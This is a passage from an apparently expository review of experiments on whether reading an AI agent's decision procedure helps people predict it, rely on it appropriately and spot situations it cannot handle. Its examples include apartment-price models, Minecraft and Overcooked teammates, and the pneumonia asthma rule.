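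A more basic limit of the experiment is that every participant saw a procedure, so the results show that a tree works better than text, but not how much either adds to watching the car. Lage and colleagues cite experiments on apartment prices that do compare seeing a model with not seeing it, and people simulated the model less accurately when it was hidden or longer. Participants in the driving study also answered the same questions about the same clips twice, so some of any improvement could be due to practice. They took only about 18 minutes on average, and people might learn to use an unfamiliar format if they had more time. The simulated car also put nobody at risk.

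People don't always prefer the explanation format that helps them most, so letting them choose could do harm. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people guided a self-driving car through a simulated city while the car gave them directions and explained these with text, decision trees or maps of the important features. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people followed bad directions less often when the system considered both their preferences and their performance than when it considered only their preferences.

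### Feeling that one understands

Many researchers ask people whether they understand an agent instead of testing whether they can predict it. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which compared seven types of explanation among 286 participants, some of whom received no explanation. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Depending on the group, it justified its suggestions with a small decision tree, similar past cases, the probability of each answer or another type of explanation.

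Afterwards, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how well they had understood the assistant, including whether they could repeat the steps it had taken to reach its conclusion. The average score was 164 with the decision tree and 158 with no explanation, not a significant difference. Only one type of explanation scored significantly higher than no explanation, with an average of 177. It named the second most likely answer and described what would have to be different for the assistant to choose it. Probabilities scored lowest, at 145.

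The type of explanation had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, their trust or how often they accepted the assistant's suggestions. Participants who felt they understood the assistant tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.56), but feeling that they understood it was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.15). A user's sense of understanding may therefore be a poor guide to whether their trust is justified.

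The study provides little evidence about whether reading an agent's real procedure helps people predict it. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the trees did not show how any real assistant worked. They also told participants that a different assistant was answering each question, so participants had no reason to build a mental model of one assistant and use it on the next question.

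### At what size does simulation fail?

Lage and colleagues varied the length of a procedure. They wrote rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. The rules were 2, 5 or 10 lines long and stayed in view. People took roughly one second longer for each extra line, but they did not become clearly less accurate.

New concepts slowed people down more, by about six seconds each. A rule writer might, for example, define "bad weather" as rain or strong wind and then use the term in later lines. People were faster when the rules repeated the full conditions than when they used a named concept, so engineers who shorten a procedure by defining terms may make it harder to follow.

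"What if" questions were harder than simulation questions. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter of the odds for simulation questions in the medicine version, and less than a fifth in the food version. For example, people who got 95% of the simulation questions right would get about 82% of the "what if" questions right in the medicine version and about 78% in the food version.

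These results come from people who could already read such rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants but analysed only 367, because they excluded those who failed the practice questions. They believed many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too difficult. Real users who find the rules too difficult would still have to supervise their agents.

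Piltaver and colleagues found a similar pattern with decision trees that had 3 to 11 endpoints and sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. Sixty-nine computing students, researchers and other specialists did the simplest task, and 52 did the rest.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Find the class that the tree gives to one animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% |
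| Say which facts must change, must stay the same or don't matter for the tree to give a different class | 87.7% |
| Find the property that makes some members of a class unusual | 72.8% |

Time and perceived difficulty depended most on how far down the tree people had to go to find an answer, and less on the total number of endpoints. This helps explain why people can still simulate single decisions as a tree grows. Each decision takes three yes-or-no answers in a balanced tree with 8 endpoints, and only ten in one with 1,024. A supervisor might manage to trace one decision through the larger tree, but she would have to read all of it to know everything the agent might do.

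An agent also makes many decisions in a row. If a user simulates each one correctly 97.6% of the time and her errors are independent, she will get ten consecutive decisions right only about 78% of the time. Even this assumes she knows the facts at each step. Lage et al. and Piltaver et al. gave participants the facts of each case, whereas participants in the driving study had to judge the traffic from a video.

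People who can read the format can simulate single decisions from trees and rule sets with around ten lines or endpoints, as long as they have the procedure in front of them and know the relevant facts. At the same sizes, they make noticeably more mistakes about what would change a decision or what is unusual about the rules as a whole. The experiments stopped while people were still simulating single decisions well, so they don't show at what size people start to fail. Lage and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could read a tree with 5,000 nodes as easily as one with five. They are surely right, but for the many sizes between those tested and 5,000 nodes, an engineer would have to test her own procedure on the people who will use it.

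## Does it help people judge the agent's competence and rely on it in the right cases?

Predicting what an agent will do helps a user only if she also judges how well it will perform and uses that judgement to decide whether to let it act.

To test whether seeing how an agent decides helps, researchers can ask people how much they trust the agent, count how often they rely on it, or check whether they rely on it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Israelsen and Ahmed's argument is about relying on the agent in the right cases, but trust ratings are much easier to collect.

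### Explainability and stated trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor.

This is good evidence that people tend to trust explainable systems more, but it can't show whether the systems deserve that trust. Suppose explanations raise trust ratings by one point both for a system that is right 95% of the time and for one that is right 40% of the time. The correlation would be positive, even though explanations had moved users of the bad system towards over-trust. It would also be positive if explanations raised trust only in the good system.

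The correlation also doesn't establish cause. Engineers who make the effort to explain their systems may also build better ones, and people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. Explainability also covers more than letting people read a decision procedure. It includes post hoc explanations, which can persuade people without describing how the system decides.

Trust ratings are also only a rough guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. People who used the system's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. They may have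 checked the evidence because they already doubted the system, or checking may have led them to doubt it.

### Counting the right cases

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure whether people rely on advice in the right cases. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The researchers need the initial answer because someone who agrees with correct advice may simply have known the answer already. They leave out cases in which the initial answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

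relative AI reliance = (wrong initial answers corrected by following the advice) ÷ (all wrong initial answers that met correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (correct initial answers kept despite the advice) ÷ (all correct initial answers that met wrong advice)

Suppose a user starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice in 40 cases. She switches to the correct answer in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and she under-relies on the AI in the other 10. In another 20 cases, she starts with the correct answer and receives wrong advice. She keeps her answer in 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40, and she over-relies on the AI in the other 12.

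Either ratio can mislead on its own, because a person can score 1 on it without distinguishing good advice from bad. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice gets the opposite scores.

The user in the example gets 38 of 60 answers right. She would have got 40 right by following the AI every time, so judging each case left her with two fewer correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To meet this standard with the same relative AI reliance, she would have to keep at least 11 of her 20 correct answers.

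The standard is strict. A user who always follows a better adviser fails it because she only equals the adviser's performance, even though that may be the best she can do. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which have a pattern that people can detect. If all of an AI's errors are random, a user should always follow it if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic.

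In 2019, Bansal and colleagues wrote that a user in that situation needs to learn what they called the agent's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. For the hospital robot that completes 90% of its trips on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, the boundary roughly depends on whether the floor is dry or wet. Suppose a porter completes 70% of trips on any floor. A nurse who knows the boundary sends the robot when the floor is dry and the porter when it is wet. If three-quarters of trips are on dry floors, 85% of her deliveries succeed, compared with 80% if she always sends the robot and 70% if she always sends the porter.

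The nurse can learn this boundary by watching the robot on wet days, without knowing how it decides. Reading its short decision tree might not help, because none of the tree's questions are about the floor.

The two ratios are also harder to use with an agent that acts than with one that gives advice. A supervisor would have to write down her own plan before seeing the agent's, which she may not have time to do, and researchers would have to know which plan was better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, treats the ratios as one of three main approaches and finds limited research on whether they are valid across different kinds of task.

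### Explanations and wrong advice

When advice is wrong, an explanation could in theory make people either more or less likely to accept it. They might notice that the explanation makes no sense and reject the advice, or they might accept it because a system that can explain its advice seems competent.

The evidence is mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list ten results from five earlier studies, in which explanations improved appropriate reliance three times, worsened it three times and made no difference four times. Only one of the ten results was for an explanation of the model as a whole. That explanation described how important each input was, and it had no effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found that adding explanations to AI help made no significant difference to people's performance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that explanations have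 rarely brought the expected benefits.

Some of the confusion may arise because explanations make people follow more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included similar examples with explanations that only listed the important features. Examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9%, but people who saw them had a relative self-reliance between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanation. Examples would have looked successful if only the first result had been reported.

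*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar result for explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the difference was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice. If most advice is correct, people can improve their overall results just by following more of it.

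### Showing people the rules

Most of these experiments explained single pieces of advice. *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006) instead showed people the rules that a decision aid used. Ninety students each played the mayor of a simulated San Francisco and tried to improve the city's health by adding hospitals, housing and other facilities. The aid's 18 rules each linked a problem in the city to a remedy, and the aid displayed one suggestion at a time.

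A third of the students saw the rule behind each suggestion as text, a third saw it as a diagram with some text, and a third saw only the suggestion. Half of each group had an aid with a 75% chance of making a good suggestion, and the other half had one with a 25% chance.

The students filled in a trust questionnaire after a practice session, in which the aid made no mistakes, and again after ten minutes of the real game, in which it made some. Their ratings mostly fell, as one would expect. Seeing the rules did not significantly affect how much they lowered their ratings of the aid's competence, its reliability or their faith in it.

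Showing the algorithm did affect two other ratings. On a five-point scale, students' sense that they understood the aid fell by 0.05 points with the text, 0.40 with the diagram and 0.49 without the rules. Their personal attachment to the aid fell least with the diagram. Oduor concluded that showing the algorithm had a direct effect on trust. That conclusion is too strong if trust depends mainly on whether people think the aid is competent.

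The students could not have learned from the rules how competent their aid was, because Oduor used the same algorithm for the reliable and the unreliable aid and changed only how often each picked a good suggestion. They could judge competence better from the running count of the aid's errors, which every student had on the screen.

The students' behaviour offers slightly more support for showing the rules. Students who saw the diagram followed an average of 8.8 suggestions from the reliable aid and 5.9 from the unreliable one. Students who didn't see it did not follow the reliable aid significantly more often than the unreliable one. But the overall test narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the comparison within the diagram group seems to have counted each student's sessions separately, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

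Relying on the right aid affected the city's health. Oduor sorted the students by how often they followed the aid and how often they acted on their own, then compared the average health of their cities.

| What the student mostly did | Reliable aid | Unreliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid | 54.7 | 38.4 |
| Acted alone | 44.9 | 62.5 |

Students whose reliance matched the aid's reliability had healthier cities. But Oduor grouped students by their behavior rather than by what they saw, so the figures don't show that reading the rules led anyone to rely on the aid more appropriately.

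### Working alongside an agent

Oduor's aid only made suggestions, but Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied an agent that acted on its own. People built a house with a robot teammate in the video game Minecraft. The robot collected materials and made some of the parts. The person did all the building and could also collect materials. The robot used two small decision trees, each with four endpoints. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's next action.

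In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions: with no information about how the robot decided, with a short phrase giving the trees' current output, and with the trees themselves, the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game and asked questions about it. Both displays helped people understand how the robot was deciding, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of its behaviour. This is better evidence that seeing an agent's procedure helps people predict it than the driving experiment in the previous section, which had no group without a procedure.

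The second experiment tested whether the displays also helped people work with the robot. Thirty people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, built the house with the robot under each of the three conditions. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the researchers had programmed all three the same way. The researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how long each had taken to build the house alone beforehand.

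The novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase, a status message, than with no information. They got no such benefit from the trees, which showed the decision procedure, and were significantly slower with the trees than with the phrase.

The experts were slower with the displays than without them, and slower when they saw both parts of the robot's procedure than when they saw only the part that chose its actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the displays took experts more time than they saved by understanding the robot better, because a cooperative robot already behaved much as they expected. This is plausible, but the groups were small and the researchers decided to split the participants only after seeing their building times.

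People's opinions of the robot improved even when their performance did not. They rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw the trees than when they had no information, although its abilities were the same. Among those who saw only the part that chose its actions, the trees also raised trust. The experiment can't show whether people underrated the robot without the trees or overrated it with them.

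People also had little reason to distrust the robot, because the researchers had adjusted it in a pilot study to make it highly cooperative. They measured success by how long the team took to finish the house. The results are therefore better evidence about how reading hinders fast work than about whether it helps people catch an agent's mistakes.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reduced this drawback by letting people look at the agent's tree between rounds. Fifty people each played four rounds in two kitchens of Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which a person and an agent earn points by delivering soups. One kitchen had a barrier, so the players had to pass things to each other. In the open kitchen they could work separately, but sharing ingredients let them make more valuable soups.

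Ten people played with each type of agent:

- an agent with a decision tree that the person could view and edit between rounds
- an agent that retrained itself between rounds and then displayed its new tree
- an agent with a fixed tree that the person could view
- an agent with the same fixed tree, which the person could not view
- an agent with a fixed neural network, which the person could not view.

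The best test of whether seeing the tree helps is the comparison between people who could view the fixed tree and those who couldn't, because both groups had identical agents. Paleja and colleagues found no objective benefit from viewing it. The trees were small enough to read, with only two or three endpoints, but people may have worked out such simple behaviour just by playing. An endpoint could also give probabilities for several actions, so a reader still wouldn't know exactly what the agent would do next. With ten people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

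In the barrier kitchen, teams with the neural network scored significantly higher than teams with any of the tree-based agents. In the open kitchen, they scored higher than all except the teams that could edit their trees. But the neural network was already a stronger player. In simulations with artificial partners, it had averaged 403 points in the barrier kitchen and 295 in the open kitchen, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The team scores therefore don't show that people coordinate better with agents they can't inspect.

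In the open kitchen, teams did better when the person could edit the agent's decision tree than when they could only view a fixed one. Scores there improved over the four rounds for teams that could edit the tree and for teams whose agent retrained itself, but not for teams with fixed agents. No group improved significantly in the barrier kitchen. People familiar with decision trees improved more in the open kitchen, so the benefits of editing may depend on technical knowledge.

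Readable procedures let people edit an agent as well as inspect it, and in this experiment editing was the bigger advantage. But editing the agent's tree makes the agent more competent, whereas the supervisor Israelsen and Ahmed describe learns how competent it already is. A team's score can therefore rise because the agent has improved, even if the person is no better at judging when to rely on it.

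*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used the same game with an agent that works on two levels. The upper level chooses a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and the lower level carries it out. Because people can understand the names of the subtasks, the researchers could report the agent's real choices instead of building an explanation afterwards. Of the 38 participants, 14 read short messages about these choices, 10 heard them and 14 received none.

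Participants who received messages scored an average of 114.2 points, compared with 125.0 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small to detect effects of the size they observed. Their figures give a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the messages, from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The experiment provides no evidence that the messages helped, but it can't rule out a small benefit or a large drop in scores.

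People who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per session, those who read them by 8.0 and those without them by 5.4, but these differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha nevertheless suggest that explanations may help people learn faster without raising their best performance. Several people in the text group said they didn't notice the messages until later sessions. People who heard the messages tended to find the agent less trustworthy, perhaps because it sometimes changed its subtask after announcing it. The messages gave only the agent's current choice, not the rules or calculations behind it.

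### Describing the process or admitting possible bias

Another experiment compared a description of how a system decides with a warning about where it might go wrong. In it, 160 people estimated the calories in 15 dishes from around the world, choosing from four answers for each. An AI assistant that was right about three-quarters of the time then gave its answer and an explanation. People indicated whether they thought the assistant could do better than they could, and chose which of the two answers to submit. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one.

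The study had four groups of 40 people. One group received a basic explanation with the data source and the calorie count. For each of the other three, the assistant also stressed either how uncertain it was, how it had reached its answer, or how its data might be biased. The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a person believed in and chose the party that gave the better answer, or either party when the answers were equally good.

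The table also shows the share of rounds in which people chose an answer at least as good as the alternative, regardless of what they said they believed.

| Focus of the explanation | Appropriate trust | Chose an answer at least as good | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 41.8% | 74.5% | 5.0% |
| Uncertainty | 43.3% | 71.8% | 5.3% |
| Decision process | 41.0% | 71.2% | 6.5% |
| Possible bias | 55.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |

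People trusted the agent appropriately more often when they were warned that it might be biased than when they were told how it made decisions. Describing the decision process did no better than the basic explanation. The warning raised appropriate trust by 13.4 percentage points over the basic explanation, but raised the share of good choices by only 2.5 points. Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from people acting in line with their stated beliefs more often.

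Some of the inconsistency was deliberate. One participant admitted that he or she had called the assistant better and then not chosen it, to see what would happen to the score. Others didn't want to risk points on a dish like one the assistant had already got wrong. For a user deciding whether to depend on an agent, the quality of these choices matters more than whether they match what she says about trust.

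The participants also gave a running trust rating from 0 to 100. Explanations that stressed uncertainty raised this rating by about 8 points but did not make trust significantly more appropriate. Warnings about bias made trust more appropriate without significantly raising the rating, so an engineer who relied on the rating alone would have wrongly chosen the explanations that stressed uncertainty.

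The poor result for describing the decision process is only weak evidence against inspection, because people were given descriptions the researchers had written, such as that the assistant had found a similar dish in its training data. They never saw the actual procedure of the image-recognition program behind the assistant.

The warnings about bias did not make people more cautious. Over-trust was, if anything, slightly more common with them, and the researchers think the warnings mainly increased trust. One participant took such a warning as a sign of competence, calling an assistant that admitted its data was biased "more trustworthy than my common sense because I haven't seen the data".

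## Does it help people notice situations the agent cannot handle?

Israelsen and Ahmed also expect a user who has read the decision procedure to know which situations the agent treats as normal, so that she can step in when it meets something else. This skill is separate from those in the last two sections, because a user may predict an agent's actions correctly and know how well it does in normal situations, but still not notice when a situation is abnormal.

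### A threshold is not a range

A decision procedure includes the thresholds at which the agent's action changes, but seldom the range of inputs its engineers built it for. Under its three-rule tree, the escort vehicle turns if the estimated chance of a pursuer ahead exceeds 0.3, and otherwise goes straight if under 10 minutes remain. Suppose the pursuer jams the roadside sensors, so that no reports arrive and the program that combines them leaves the estimate at 0.1. With eight minutes left, the vehicle goes straight, as it would on an empty road. Working sensors might have raised the estimate to 0.8, and the vehicle would have turned.

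A supervisor who has memorized the tree will correctly predict what the vehicle does, because 0.1 is below 0.3 and eight minutes is less than ten. Being right may even reassure her. But an estimate of 0.1 can mean either that working sensors have found little sign of a pursuer or that no sensor is working, and the rules treat both cases the same way. To tell them apart, she needs to know when the last report arrived, and nothing in the tree would lead her to check.

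An extra rule that stopped the vehicle if no sensor had reported for five minutes would detect silent sensors, but not sensors that a cleverer pursuer had manipulated to report empty roads. The rule would also sometimes stop the convoy needlessly, because these sensors report only occasionally even when they work.

Engineers can't write down the full range of situations an agent can handle. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide the factors that affect an agent's performance into those its designers considered and those they didn't. In their example, the designers of a delivery truck that relies on ground sensors considered how the truck normally moves and how its pursuers typically behave, but may not have considered how unusual weather affects the sensors. Designers can't list factors they overlooked. Even the assumptions they made knowingly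 may be too numerous to list, and programs that checked them all could need more computing power than the agent itself. Some broken assumptions also only make failure more likely, so the agent may keep working for a while.

A reader of the procedure therefore has to notice for herself that something about the current case is odd. Experiments can test whether seeing the procedure helps her do this.

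### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a model decides helps people notice situations it cannot handle. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

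The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Each bathroom added $350,000, however small the apartment. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other also used the number of bedrooms and total rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

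The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group had no model. The others saw either the two-feature model or the eight-feature model. About half of the people with each model could see the amounts it used, and the rest saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. Both versions of the model gave the same price for all but one of the test apartments, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

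Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own price. The first ten were ordinary, with these average results:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between the model's price and their own | Error in their own price |
|---|---|---|---|
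| Two features, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model simulated it best by a wide margin. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst, behind even people who saw no workings. Adding up eight products mentally is hard, and people who saw no workings could at least guess from the practice prices.

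Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at anticipating its prices, but they followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the prices from the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, they would all have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price.

The twelfth apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no real selling price, but they were confident that the model's price was much too high. Everyone could see that the apartment had three bathrooms, and people who saw the model's workings could also see that it added $350,000 for each one. Even so, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw the price without the workings.

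The model also overpriced the eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. But people who saw the model's workings made larger errors in estimating the real selling price than people who didn't, and people who had no model were the most accurate.

Participants might have accepted strange prices because New York prices all seem strange to outsiders. In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones, and recruited 750 new people. The main results were the same.

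The third experiment did not find the effect. A thousand people first priced all twelve apartments without having seen any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their prices. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final price − initial price| ÷ |model's price − initial price|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, people again followed the two-feature model whose workings they could see no more closely than the eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. But this time, people who saw a model's workings were no worse than the others at rejecting the inflated prices.

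Goldstein and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's price stayed on the screen while they set their own price. Those who had worked out that the model would add to the price for every bathroom therefore had a high number in front of them. People who couldn't see the model's workings wrongly assumed that it would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a better anchor.

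The other suggested reason is information overload. The model's numbers may have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people had already studied every apartment before the model appeared.

The researchers tested this explanation in a fourth experiment with 800 people, who all used the two-feature model and didn't have to guess its price. Half saw a message when an apartment had an unusual combination of features and might be an outlier. Two apartments were unusual, the one from before and an even odder one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows the average prices people gave for them.

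| What people saw | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Workings visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Workings hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Workings visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Workings hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who didn't. With the warning, the two groups' prices did not differ significantly. Nobody had guessed the model's price, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the only cause of the higher prices.

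Information overload could explain these results, but the researchers didn't track where people looked or ask them to think aloud. Seeing the calculation may also have made the price seem justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each gives people some reason to believe the total, which a price shown alone does not.

The warning was easy to provide because the researchers knew which apartments were odd. Outside an experiment, another program would have to detect the odd cases, and it would have limits too. Goldstein and colleagues recommend training such a program where possible, and asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's. They also suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them. Israelsen and Ahmed had a similar idea, in which a supervisor decides when to look at the procedure. But a user who doesn't notice that a case is odd has no reason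 to ask.

These results may not carry over to people who supervise an agent. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee and lost nothing if they priced an apartment badly. Unlike an agent, the price model took no actions and left the final answer to a person who was in no hurry. Following the model also took arithmetic, whereas a supervisor can follow a short decision tree without any. However, the number of bathrooms was in plain view, and a jammed sensor might not be. If people miss an oddity on the screen in front of them, they seem unlikely to do better with one they would have to look for.

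The researchers write that they could easily see from the model's visible workings that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they used this flaw to design the unusual apartments. Unlike the participants, they were looking for a weakness and didn't have to estimate prices.

### The asthma rule

Medical researchers had found a more dangerous flaw in a similar way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home.

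Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Without it, their risk would have been much higher than that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

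The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model that assigns a weight to each feature. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

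Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients, of whom about 11% had died. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(heart rate) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or a coloured map that a doctor can look at. The full model had 56 of them. The model converts the total score into a probability of death using 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50%. As an invented example, suppose a patient's other features add up to −1.0 and asthma contributes −0.3. Her predicted risk is then about 21%. If a doctor redraws the asthma graph so that asthma contributes +0.3, the prediction rises to about 33%, and the rest of the model does not change.

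The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two patterns the researchers had not known about. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients got more care and got it sooner, but had not confirmed this. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explained that the rules from the 1990s had not included chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned about both. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another model has learned from the same data.

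This is good evidence that reading a procedure can reveal that it doesn't suit the situation in which people plan to use it. The asthma rule was accurate for patients who received hospital care but dangerous for deciding who should get it. The rule doesn't mention intensive care, so readers had to know enough medicine to find it suspicious and enough about hospitals to explain it. The model's graph for heart rate shows how much investigation this can take. It gave nearly the same risk for every rate from 40 to 120, which looked odd. When the researchers checked, they found that this part of the curve crossed a gap in the data. No rates in that range had been recorded, apparently because staff had entered a zero for any rate they considered normal.

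The heart-rate curve has the same problem as the jammed sensors, because the procedure gives an answer even for inputs it has no basis to judge. Caruana and colleagues planned to address this by showing, beside each curve, how many patients the data contained at each value. A doctor could then see where the model had little data behind its predictions. This would help with unusual values of a single feature but not necessarily with unusual combinations, since three bathrooms and 726 square feet might each look ordinary on their own graphs.

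The pneumonia case is a success story rather than an experiment. Nobody counted the dangerous patterns that the readers missed, and by 2015 the readers already knew to look for asthma. The method is also harder to use on larger models. Caruana and colleagues had data with 3,956 features for a second model, which predicted whether patients would soon return to hospital, and they discussed its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model. They recommend sorting the terms by importance when there are so many. But a rule that endangers a few unusual patients may have little effect on overall accuracy, so some ways of sorting would put it near the bottom.

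The readers of the pneumonia model had a different job from the people pricing apartments, which probably explains much of the difference in results. The readers inspected the model before anyone used it, with no patient waiting for a decision, and could fix the problems they found. The people pricing apartments saw the model's workings while they were trying to estimate prices. A supervisor in the middle of a pursuit is in much the same position, so she might do better to read the tree before the pursuit starts.

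### Agents that report their own limits

Instead of expecting users to find an agent's limits, engineers can program the agent to estimate them. Israelsen and Ahmed have worked on this approach with others for years under the name "factorized machine self-confidence". The self-confidence is a set of calculated scores, and it is "factorized" because each score covers a different reason why the agent might fail. There are five:

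- **Alignment with the user's intent:** whether the agent has turned the user's wishes into the right goal
- **Model and data validity:** whether the agent's model of the world matches what it observes
- **Solver quality:** whether its planning program, which usually has to take shortcuts, finds good enough plans for this task
- **Expected outcome:** whether the likely results of the plan meet the user's standard
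- **Past performance:** how this agent and others have done on similar tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues explain the scores with the road network from the escort story, but the vehicle is now a truck delivering doughnuts, chased by a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. If the gang has caught the truck on these roads before, the score for past performance should be low. If the dispatcher adds a stop far from the destination, the expected outcome should get worse. They have worked out detailed calculations only for expected outcome and solver quality. For solver quality, they compare the plans of the truck's quick planner with those of a more thorough planner that they trust. Running the thorough planner every time would take too long, so a small neural network predicts how well the thorough planner would have done.

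*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used a simple version of the expected-outcome score. A simulated robot crossed a grid to reach a goal. It lost 1 point per move, gained 100 at the goal and lost 100 if it fell into a crater. Before each task, a program simulated the crossing 100 times and compared the scores with a minimum acceptable score of 0.

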